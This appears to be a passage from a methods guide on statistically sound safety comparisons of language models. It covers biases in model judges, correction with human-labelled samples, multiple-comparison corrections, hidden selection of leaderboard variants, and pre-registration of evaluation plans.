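A judge can distort a safety comparison only if its errors depend on something that differs between the models, and style is an obvious candidate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024 on answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. They altered answers in ways that should not affect safety, for instance by putting "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of ten otherwise unchanged tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy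 theory.

In one experiment, judge models compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added, and had to say which was safer or declare a tie. A tie was always correct. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, and eight other judges also favoured it, by 39 to 83 points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, so two evaluators using different judges could make opposite errors when scoring a model that tends to apologise.

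In a second experiment, which was closer to real use, the judges compared answers from two different models, then compared them again after the researchers altered all of one model's answers. The table gives the largest change in how often a model won.

| Change to the answers | Largest change in win rate among the 11 judges |
|---|---|
| Swap the order in which the judge sees them | 29 points |
| Add an apology at the start | 15 points |
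| Cite a made-up authority | 8 points, against the altered answers |
| Rephrase at greater length | 2 points, against the altered answers |
| Offer further help at the end | 2 points |

The evaluator can control for answer order by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The effect of an apology is harder to remove because the apology is part of the answer. The experiment compared adding no apologies with adding one to every answer, whereas real models differ in how often they apologise. If the effect is proportional to that frequency, a model that apologises in 20 percentage points more of its answers would gain about 3 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These figures come from judges that compare two answers, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a judge that scores one answer at a time.

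Random instability did much less harm than bias did. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran the judges at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the models' win rates moved by only half a point because most of the changes cancelled out.

They also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best jury combined three models chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. Choosing jurors this way requires the evaluator to know their biases already, and it gives her another choice to make.

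### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Evaluators usually defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with human raters on a sample of answers. This is not enough, because overall agreement doesn't show which model's answers the judge gets wrong. Both judges in the earlier calculation give the same verdict as a perfect human rater on 97.6% of the two models' combined answers, with a kappa of 0.78. Yet one creates no false difference between the models, while the other creates one almost every time on a large benchmark. When calculated separately for each model, the second judge's kappa is 0.71 for A and 0.85 for B. An evaluator might notice that gap in a large sample but would probably miss it in a small one.

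Arawjo simulated many kinds of judge error and found that, for several common measures of agreement between judge and human scores, the risk of a false positive is greatest when agreement is high. On five-point ratings, the risk peaked when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was about 0.80 to 0.90, values that researchers routinely describe as excellent. The false positive rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk kept rising as the correlation between judge and human scores increased.

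The likely reason is that a judge with low agreement gives scores that are mostly noise, and noise hides false differences along with real ones. As the noise falls, agreement rises and a small bias towards one group becomes easier to detect. For safe-or-unsafe scores, a higher kappa does go with fewer false positives, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time.

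Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had already marked the essays. He had six small language models from different providers mark them too, and averaged their marks. He then imagines a researcher who checks this panel in the approved way. She has two people mark 30 random essays per topic without knowing the topic, and gets a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement". She then tests the panel's marks and finds that quality differs by topic (p = 0.00019).

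The same comparison using the human marks for all 860 essays gives p = 0.47. This does not prove that the topics are equal, but it leaves no evidence for the difference the researcher would have published. The panel had marked essays on one topic 0.15 points too high, on a scale from 1 to 5, and those on another 0.06 points too low. Averaging the six judges' marks didn't help because they erred in the same direction.

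A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a second example, which uses simulated data, a new writing style improves feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives longer texts higher scores and the new style is shorter. The judge's scores show a difference of −0.08 points, even though their intraclass correlation with the human ratings is 0.83. After a statistical correction, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points.

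### Correcting the comparison with a human sample

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced that correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It allows the judge to be biased and uses people to measure the bias. For two models that answered the same items, it works like this:

1. The judge scores both models' answers to every item.
2. The evaluator draws a random subset of items, and people score both models' answers to those items without knowing which model wrote them.
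3. On that subset, the evaluator compares the gap between the models according to the judge with the gap according to the people. The difference between the two gaps estimates the judge's error.
4. She adds the correction to the judge's gap on the remaining items.
5. She widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the correction.

Write J for the judge's score of model A's answer minus its score of model B's answer on the same item, and H for the same difference in human scores. The corrected difference in means and its standard error are:

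corrected gap = mean of J on unlabelled items + mean of (H − J) on labelled items

SE = √[ var(J) / N + var(H − J) / n ]

N is the number of unlabelled items and n is the number of labelled ones. A test on raw judge scores leaves out the second term under the root. That term shrinks only when people label more items, no matter how many items the judge scores.

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 items and people label 400 of them. On the other 3,600, the judge flags 270 of model A's answers and 198 of model B's, a gap of 2 percentage points. On the labelled items, the judge flags 31 of A's answers and 22 of B's, a gap of 2.25 points, but people flag only 21 and 19, a gap of 0.5 points. The judge therefore overstated the gap on the labelled items by 1.75 points. Subtracting that from the 2-point gap on the other items gives a corrected gap of 0.25 points.

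Suppose the judge gives the two models different verdicts on 288 of the unlabelled items, which makes var(J) 0.0796. Suppose also that the judge and the people disagree about 21 answers, each on a different item, which makes var(H − J) 0.0523. The standard error is then √(0.0796/3,600 + 0.0523/400), or 1.24 points, and most of it comes from the second term.

| Analysis | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
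|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores on all 4,000 items | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Human scores on 400 items | 0.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 |
| Corrected, judge at full weight | 0.25 | −2.2 to 2.7 |
| Corrected, judge at weight 0.52 | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.3 |

The raw scores would have led to a confident and unfounded claim that B is safer. But the simple correction is hardly more precise than ignoring the judge and using the 400 human scores. The last row uses a refinement that gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

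corrected gap = mean of H on labelled items + λ × (mean of J on unlabelled items − mean of J on labelled items)

At λ = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human scores. In this example, the interval is narrowest at λ = 0.52.

The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge scores. With a judge, n labelled items give about the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)) labelled items without one, where T is the total number of items. Here the relevant ρ², between H and J, is 0.42, so the 400 labelled items give about the same precision as 640 would without a judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. In the essay example, 30 marks per topic with the correction gave about the same precision as 47 without it.

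This helps explain why Baumann and colleagues were less impressed by corrections. Their models did poorly on many tasks, and a correction can add little when the judge's scores track human labels poorly. They also tested different corrections from Arawjo's. Still, both studies found that using human labels alone controlled false positives much better than using raw model scores. A correction's advantage over human labels alone is extra statistical power, which it can provide only if the judge is good.

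### What the correction needs

Arawjo tested nine corrected tests in about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no true difference. Their average false positive rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%, but reached 10% to 12.5% in the worst individual settings. He then used scores from real judges in a deliberately harsh set-up where a different judge scored each group. Uncorrected tests gave false positives at least 57% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for corrected tests. Much the same problem arises when an evaluator compares a new model's scores with last year's model's scores from an older version of the judge. She can avoid it by rescoring the old answers with the current judge.

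These results assume that the evaluator randomly selects the items that people label. Teams often have people label the answers that look suspicious or that the judge was unsure about, and the judge's error on those answers is a poor guide to its error on the rest. In simulations with strongly non-random selection, the worst false positive rate was about 20% for paired tests of two groups and 59% for one test of several groups. Some corrections, including the two that Baumann and colleagues tried, allow unequal sampling if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection and uses it in the calculation.

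She must also develop the judge on data other than the labelled items. If she edits its prompt after seeing its mistakes on those items, the judge will do better on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating. The human scores must also be sound, because the method moves the estimate towards the raters' judgements. If an apology sways the raters too, the corrected gap will contain their bias.

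The correction can also understate uncertainty when unsafe answers are rare. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per model, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. But if a model's unsafe rate is 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 random answers include no unsafe ones. The judge and the raters may then agree on every labelled answer, in which case the formula assumes the judge makes no errors and adds nothing to the interval. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per model, with one judge error in each direction. This keeps the interval from being far too narrow, but more human labels are still needed to find out how the judge scores real unsafe answers.

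The correction also requires an evaluator to choose how many items to label, who labels them, how to combine ratings when raters disagree, and how to set λ. She can still try several judges and report only the one with the best corrected result, which is p-hacking. She could settle these choices before scoring, though that is awkward if a better judge comes out between the plan and the test. If she can repeat the random draw of items to label, that is another choice. When Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test found a difference between topics in 15 of the draws, which is the intended 5%. At that rate, someone who kept drawing until a difference appeared would need only about 20 draws on average.

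## Comparing many models, benchmarks and unreported variants

Release reports and leaderboards usually cover more than two models, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on four benchmarks takes 60 tests. If the models don't differ, an evaluator who runs all 60 tests at the 0.05 level should expect three false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%.

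The tests aren't independent, because each model's score on a benchmark enters five of them. If the benchmark happens to contain few of the items that model A fails on, A looks good against all five other models, because it answers the same items in every comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests.

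Under normal theory, if six models are equally good and their scores are all equally correlated, the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive) is about 37% on one benchmark and about 84% across four benchmarks with separate items. The expected number of false positives across the four benchmarks is still three, because dependence between comparisons doesn't change the average. Dependence does make false positives cluster, often around one model that scored unusually high or low by chance. If a model significantly beats three rivals on one benchmark, that is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

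### Four corrections

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B in six harm categories. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the cutoff for each under three corrections.

| Category | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Fraud | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Self-harm | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
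| Cyberattacks | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Harassment | 0.047 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Privacy | 0.410 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and only the weapons result is significant at that level. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate tests' chances.

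Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. Many papers use it, including *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which gives the rule. The method compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with α/(m − k + 1), starting with the smallest, and stops at the first failure. Weapons and fraud pass, but self-harm fails, so everything after it fails too. The guarantee holds because, if the models truly don't differ in m₀ of the categories, at least m₀ tests remain when the method reaches the first of these, and the cutoff is then at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those m₀ p-values to fall below α/m₀, which happens at most 5% of the time.

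The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits the false discovery rate, their expected share of all reported findings. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. The self-harm result's p-value of 0.026 is above its own cutoff, but the result is still reported because the cyberattack result has a larger p-value and meets its cutoff. The guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons that share a model don't strictly qualify. Under a stricter version that is valid for any dependence, no result on this list would be significant.

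Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf (2005) proposed a method that controls the family-wise error rate but measures the dependence between tests instead of assuming the worst. It needs the scores on each item, so a list of p-values isn't enough:

1. Divide each observed gap by its standard error.
2. Resample the items many times, keeping all models' scores on an item together. Each time, recompute every gap, subtract the observed gap so that the resampled data represent no difference, divide by the standard error and record the largest value, ignoring signs.
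3. Take the 95th percentile of those largest values as the cutoff, and report every gap that exceeds it.
4. Repeat with the remaining comparisons until no more pass.

When an evaluator compares all 15 pairs of six equally good models, a bootstrap method that allows for the shared models requires a slightly smaller gap than Bonferroni does, about 2.85 standard errors instead of 2.94. The difference can be much larger when tests overlap heavily, as they do when an evaluator scores the same stored answers with 36 judge set-ups. Like other bootstrap methods, this one is risky on small benchmarks, and if items come from templates, the evaluator has to resample whole templates.

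Correcting for multiple tests is harder when unsafe answers are rare. An exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level needs at least six discordant items, all favoring the same model. Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to eight for six tests and 12 for 60. A category with fewer discordant items can't produce a significant result, but including it still makes the cutoff stricter for the others. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a linguistics paper, describes the same problem with language families that contain only one or two languages, and uses a resampling method related to Holm's that accounts for it. A simpler solution is to leave out categories with too few discordant items before testing. This is safe because the number of discordant items doesn't reveal which model is ahead.

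Correcting for multiple comparisons requires fewer extra items than people often fear. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a Bonferroni correction over 40 pairs requires about 2.11 times as many items as an uncorrected test with the same power. By the same formula, 15 tests require about 1.8 times as many and 60 tests about 2.2 times.

The choice of correction can still decide the result. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that offer help beyond what the user requested, checked how its scores correlate with other benchmarks across 16 models. For one of its scores, three of six correlations were significant before correction. All three remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm. Krishnamachari recommends Benjamini-Hochberg when there are many tests and the aim is to report which ones are significant. Holm is the better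 default for a headline such as "B is safer than A on weapons", where even one false claim would be harmful.

### Which tests belong together

All these methods require the evaluator to define a family, the set of tests to correct together. A workable rule is to group tests if a significant result on any one of them would support the same claim. For example, if an evaluator will announce that B is safer when it wins in any of six categories, those six tests form a family. If she will announce it only when B wins in all six, she needs no correction, because a false announcement would require a false positive in every category without a real improvement. Requiring all six wins reduces power, since every test has to succeed.

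Researchers differ on which comparisons to include in the family that a correction covers. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) names ten comparisons in advance as its primary family and applies the Holm correction to them. It reports separate Holm analyses for secondary comparisons in an appendix. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) shows seven comparisons with a base model but corrects for all 28 pairs of systems, so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which systems score highest. *evalci* (2026), a software package, ranks nine models and corrects for all 36 pairs, although it highlights only the eight adjacent pairs in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps are not significant after correction.

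These are all reasonable choices, so the choice of family is itself a forking path. Suppose that in the evaluation with six models and four benchmarks, a developer's new model beats an older one on one benchmark with p = 0.003. Under Bonferroni, the result is significant if the family is that single comparison, the new model's five comparisons on this benchmark, or all 15 pairs on it, but not if the family is the new model's 20 comparisons on all four benchmarks or all 60 tests. An evaluator who knows the p-value can choose the family that gives the result she wants and still defend that choice on principle.

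Adding tests can also change the result. If the evaluator adds a dozen comparisons with an old model that is obviously worse, the harassment result in the table (p = 0.047) becomes significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the dozen significant results raise its cutoff to 0.0472. Under Bonferroni, the same additions lower the cutoff to 0.0028, and even the weapons result is not significant. Under Holm, the results for the original six tests don't change, because the dozen pass first and the six then face the same cutoffs as before.

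Even when the set of comparisons being corrected for is fixed, borderline results can depend on the statistical model. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three narrowly missed significance under an equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

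### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

The case against always correcting for multiple comparisons is strongest when the tests are meant to detect harm. Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, argued in 1990 that researchers who make these corrections avoid false positives only by missing more real effects. In safety testing, a false alarm may lead to a few days of further testing, while a missed increase in unsafe behaviour may reach millions of users.

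Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one on 60 sets of 400 items, and tests only for increases in the unsafe rate. In six sets, the rate has risen from 3% to 6%, with as many discordant items as in the invented benchmark. If the developer tests each set at the 0.05 level, it finds nearly five of the six increases on average and gets about three false alarms. With a Bonferroni correction, it gets almost no false alarms but finds only one or two of the increases.

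This argument supports a looser threshold for warnings but not for reassurance. When a developer claims that its new model is safer, the false positive is the dangerous error, so the risk of missing harms doesn't justify skipping the correction. Too many warnings can also be a problem, because a team that investigates three false alarms at every release may start to ignore alarms.

Using separate rules for screening and confirming avoids most of the conflict. The developer first tests all 60 sets at the 0.05 level and treats the results as leads. It then tests the seven or eight flagged sets again on 1,000 new items each, and corrects only for those tests. This confirms more than four of the six real increases on average, and keeps the chance of any false confirmation below 5%. A single round of 60 corrected tests with the same total number of items would find about two of the six. The second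 stage works only with new items, because the original results still include the chance variation that caused the false alarms. New items for a narrow kind of harm can be expensive to write, and the developer may have to act on a serious lead before confirming it.

A result that is not significant at either stage doesn't show that the model is no worse. To support that claim, Krishnamachari recommends a non-inferiority test. The evaluator sets in advance the largest worsening she would accept, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. The test therefore limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by more than the margin. If the model has to pass in every category, no correction for multiple testing is needed, for the same reason as before. But the test needs a lot of data. With 400 items, 24 of them discordant, and no observed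 gap, the one-sided 95% limit on the worsening is still about 2 points, so a benchmark of that size can't establish a much tighter margin.

### Picking the best of several private variants

A correction for multiple comparisons can include only the tests that the analyst knows about. In hidden selection, a developer privately tests several variants of a model and publishes the best score without saying how many variants it tested. Readers see one model and one comparison, so they can't correct for the others.

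Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google, all between January and March 2025. When they submitted the same model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They disclose that most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

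LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the gain. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found an increase of roughly 100 points from ten variants, but LMArena objects that this result depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This is the confirmation stage described above, but an ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of items, so no new data arrive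 to correct an inflated score.

The site, now called Arena, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they release is identical to the one they tested (Arena, 2026). This guards against developers substituting a different model, but they can still gain an advantage by testing several and picking the best.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders can't make the usual correction for hidden selection because they don't know how many variants were tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants there could be without undermining a published lead.

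The chance of getting a lucky score by testing many variants depends on how similar the variants are. If 27 variants give identical answers, testing all of them is the same as testing one. If their errors are unrelated, the developer gets 27 separate chances at a lucky score. Real variants of one model fall between these cases because they tend to fail on the same items.

In Yang and Chen's model, all scores follow a bell curve with the same variance, which they set to 1. Let w be the correlation between any two variants' scores and b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. In the worst case for the reader, every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is then:

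P(lead > m) = average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − w) )ᵏ ]

G is the luck that all the variants share when they are compared with the rival, and it is normally distributed with variance 1 + w − 2b. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so the k-th power is the chance that none of them exceeds m. If the published lead is too large to be plausibly explained by luck, at least one variant is probably better than the rival.

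The table shows the results for four values of w. For 27 variants and a b of 0.5, the first two columns of results give the lead needed, in standard errors, and the number of independent tries that would need the same lead. The last two columns show the method applied to the model that led an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard by 2.61 standard errors.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed with 27 variants | Equivalent independent tries | Hidden variants the top model's lead survives | The same, allowing for estimation error |
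|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 165 | 30 |

A lead of 1.645 would be enough with no hidden variants, and Bonferroni would require 2.90 for 27 of them. So 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones in these scenarios. The last two columns are points on what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve. They show that the top model's lead survives eight hidden variants if every pair of them correlates at 0.56 or more, but it doesn't survive 27. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tested.

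The correlation used must be the lowest between any two variants, because a single unusual variant gives the developer an extra chance at a lucky score. It must also be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. In one family of five variants that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was about 0.90 when they pooled all the items from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark, on which the variants disagreed more, contributed 91% of that average's sampling variance. When they resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single items, the correlation rose to 0.92. Outsiders can't measure these correlations for a private family, so the curve depends on an assumed correlation that readers have to judge for themselves.

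Hidden selection made no difference for most of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked one from another developer, and 391 lacked statistical support before any correction. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Ordinary sampling error therefore already undermines nearly all claims about a single place. The leaderboard may still be able to separate models far apart in the ranking, since these checks compared only neighbours, which are bound to be close in a list of 395 models. On a later version of the leaderboard, one top-five model's lead of 3.01 standard errors still had statistical support after every adjustment for 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56.

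The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that anyone tested that many variants for the leaderboard in this audit. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the variants before seeing benchmark results, so its guarantee does not hold if the developer trained new ones in response to the scores.

### Checkpoints and safety benchmarks

Yang and Chen studied capability leaderboards, but a developer choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) can inflate a safety score in the same way. Suppose 27 checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 6% on a 400-item benchmark. The lowest measured rate will average about 3.6% if their errors are independent, and about 4.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.56. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest rate is sensible, since some may really be safer, but its measured rate will usually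 be lower than its true rate. If the developer chooses on coding ability without using the safety results, this bias largely disappears.

Yang and Chen's formula is less suitable when unsafe answers are rare, because the scores no longer follow a bell curve. The error from picking the best of several checkpoints can also be worse in that case. As calculated earlier, if a model gives no unsafe answers to 520 unrelated prompts, its true rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A checkpoint with a true rate of 0.6% has a 4.4% chance of giving no unsafe answers. With 27 independent checkpoints like this, the chance that at least one gives none is 70%, and even with five it is 20%. A developer who published the 0.57% limit for the best checkpoint would be wrong far more often than 5% of the time.

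Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new model is only as safe as the old one, and the developer runs ten safety benchmarks and reports the four with the most favourable results. Ignoring ties, the new model has an 83% chance of leading on at least four of them. Chance errors are much less correlated across benchmarks with separate items than across similar checkpoints, so each extra benchmark adds a nearly independent chance of a favourable result.

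A developer with all the private results can apply a method like Romano and Wolf's to every checkpoint and benchmark, which accounts for correlations that an outsider would have to guess. Alternatively, the developer can choose a checkpoint using one set of items and measure its unsafe rate on another. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) recommends a stricter version of this, in which test data is set aside at the start and used only once, on a single model, at the end. Even knowing how many variants were tested would help outsiders, because they would know where to read the curve.

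## Fixing the analysis before the results are seen

Setting items aside for a final test works because nobody can fit an analysis to answers that don't exist yet. Pre-registration applies the same idea to every other choice in a comparison. Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes down her hypothesis and analysis and deposits them in a registry that dates them. If the plan settles every choice that matters and she hadn't seen the results when she wrote it, her choices can't depend on the data, so the stated error rate holds. The second condition is much harder to meet with AI models than with human volunteers.

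### A plan for the 400-item comparison

The table lists what a plan for a safety comparison has to specify. The entries are for the invented benchmark and are written as if models A and B had not yet been tested on its 400 items. Each item is a request for something harmful, so a refusal counts as safe.

| What to fix | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Earlier runs | Nobody on the team has run these items on either model. The team tested the system prompt on 30 other items (attached). |
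| Model versions and dates | Exact version names of A and B, queried in the first week of November 2026 |
| Items | All 400 in the attached file, no two from the same template |
| Prompts and settings | The attached system prompt, default temperature, one answer per item, at most 2,000 tokens |
| Scoring rule | Two people score all 800 answers by the attached rubric without knowing which model wrote them. A third settles disagreements. |
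| Model judge | A named version with the attached prompt scores the same answers, for exploratory use only |
| Exclusions | Rerun an unreadable answer once with the same settings. If that fails, drop the item for both models. |
| Main comparison | A's unsafe rate minus B's on all remaining items |
| Test | Two-sided mid-p McNemar test at the 0.05 level, with a 95% Bonett-Price interval |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 percentage points |
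| Number of items and stopping rule | 400. Nobody compares the models until every answer has a score, and nobody adds items afterwards. |
| Exploratory analyses | Harm categories, the judge's scores, any other prompt or temperature |

The plan should also fix the wording of the conclusion. The evaluator could commit to writing "B is safer by an amount that matters" only if the whole interval lies above 2 points, "B is safer, by an uncertain amount" only if it lies above zero, and "practically the same" only if it lies between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, the gap is 3 points, the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5, and p is 0.015, so she would have to write that B is safer by an uncertain amount. Without the plan, she could have written that B halves the unsafe rate, which is also correct because the rates are 6% and 3%.

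By writing the plan, she learns the limits of the benchmark before she pays for any answers. If the two models differ on about 6% of the 400 items, the interval will be about 5 points wide. That is too wide to fit between −2 and 2, so she won't be able to conclude that the models are practically the same. She would also need about 1,200 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

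If a benchmark is too large for people to score in full, the main comparison would depend on the model judge. The plan would then have to fix the judge's version, prompt and threshold, how many answers people will label, the random draw that selects them, and the method of correction.

A plan doesn't fix the analysis if its entries are vague. "We will exclude invalid answers" leaves open which answers count as invalid, and excluding as few as ten can remove most of the gap on this benchmark. A good way to find such omissions is to write the analysis program in advance, run it on made-up answers, including garbled ones, and note every decision the program needs that the plan doesn't contain.

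### Two published templates

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, set out a protocol for a whole evaluation, modelled on a procedure that data-mining teams have used since the late 1990s. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is evaluating the system and who will use the results. It turns this into measurable objectives, such as how narrow a confidence interval has to be, and takes stock of its budget, staff, access to the system and risks.
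2. **Evaluation design.** It surveys existing methods, chooses one for better reasons than popularity, or builds a new one, and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It circulates a written plan for comment, then deposits everything up to this point in a time-stamped repository. The deposit can be public or open only to selected outsiders.
4. **Data collection.** It checks the data, runs pilot tests if needed, collects the full set of answers and cleans them.
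5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis, and tests the assumptions behind it.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions, reviews what went well, decides what to do next, and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The first two phases cover why the team is measuring this and not something else, which a purely statistical plan would leave out. But the protocol is loose at two points that matter when comparing models. Pilot tests come after registration, and the fifth phase lets the team revise the analysis and set exclusion criteria after a first look at the data, provided it documents the changes. Documenting the changes makes them visible but doesn't restore the error rate. For the main comparison, an evaluator would do better to run pilots on separate items before registering, fix exclusions in the second phase, and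 treat anything changed in the fifth as exploratory.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. Five are existing studies that they fitted to the protocol afterwards, and the sixth is a hypothetical choice between two face-recognition systems. Nobody has yet shown that teams who follow the protocol reach different conclusions.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists 31 choices open to researchers, from the model family to retry policies. Its template requires exact version identifiers, the full text of every prompt, and limits on tokens and retries. When a model does the scoring, the template also requires that model's prompt and version.

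Researchers who need a pilot to set a test's difficulty can register the rule for adjusting it in advance. In one of her examples, they switch to harder items from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. A safety team could similarly plan to switch to harder prompts if the pilot's unsafe rates are too close to zero to compare.

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. Her 2,430 variants of the test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on her measure, where 0 means no effect. Scores across the variants ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could choose variants to report human-like anchoring "across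 three model families", no anchoring, or a reversed effect. Some of that spread is ordinary variation between the five questions, and the exercise doesn't show how often researchers exploit this freedom.

### When the answers come before the plan

An evaluator can run a public benchmark on two released models before she registers her analysis plan, so registration alone doesn't show that she wrote the plan before seeing the results. Seeing results early is harder in psychology, where a researcher has to recruit volunteers before she has any data to analyse.

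Suppose 1,000 evaluators each compare two equally safe models in ten independent harm categories. About 400 will find a p-value below 0.05 in at least one category, and each of them registers the category with the smallest p-value as their only hypothesis. If they then test it by running the same items again at temperature 0, nearly all 400 will get a significant result again, because the models will give almost the same answers. If they use new items, about 20 will get a significant result, and only about ten of those will be in the direction they registered. The plans are identical in both cases, but registration does harm when the items are reused because it makes readers trust the result more.

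John Horton and colleagues (2023) concluded that registering AI experiments has little point because they are cheap to run. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because when each run costs very little, money no longer limits how many variants a researcher tries, so something else has to. She points out that medical researchers register literature reviews even though the studies they will analyse are already published.

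She proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis, and attest that data collection has not begun. She accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie. The attestation is also harder to give than it looks, even for an honest evaluator, who may have read both developers' published safety scores before choosing a benchmark. The evaluator can't forget those scores and can only record having known them.

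Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, which also makes it harder to register after collecting answers. If a reviewer requires a different system prompt, answers that the evaluator secretly collected under the old one no longer match the plan. This works only if reviewers ask for changes that affect the result. A firmer solution is to register before something essential to the result exists.

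### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to fix the analysis in advance when a researcher uses a language model to label texts and then tests a hypothesis on the labels. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. She runs the final analysis with the first eligible model released afterwards. She can't have tuned her prompt to that model's quirks, because nobody outside the developer could use it when she registered the procedure.

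The eligibility rule has to be precise enough that someone outside the study could apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on, for example, price, benchmark scores and the share of unreadable outputs. Researchers should also state in advance what they will do when a new family appears.

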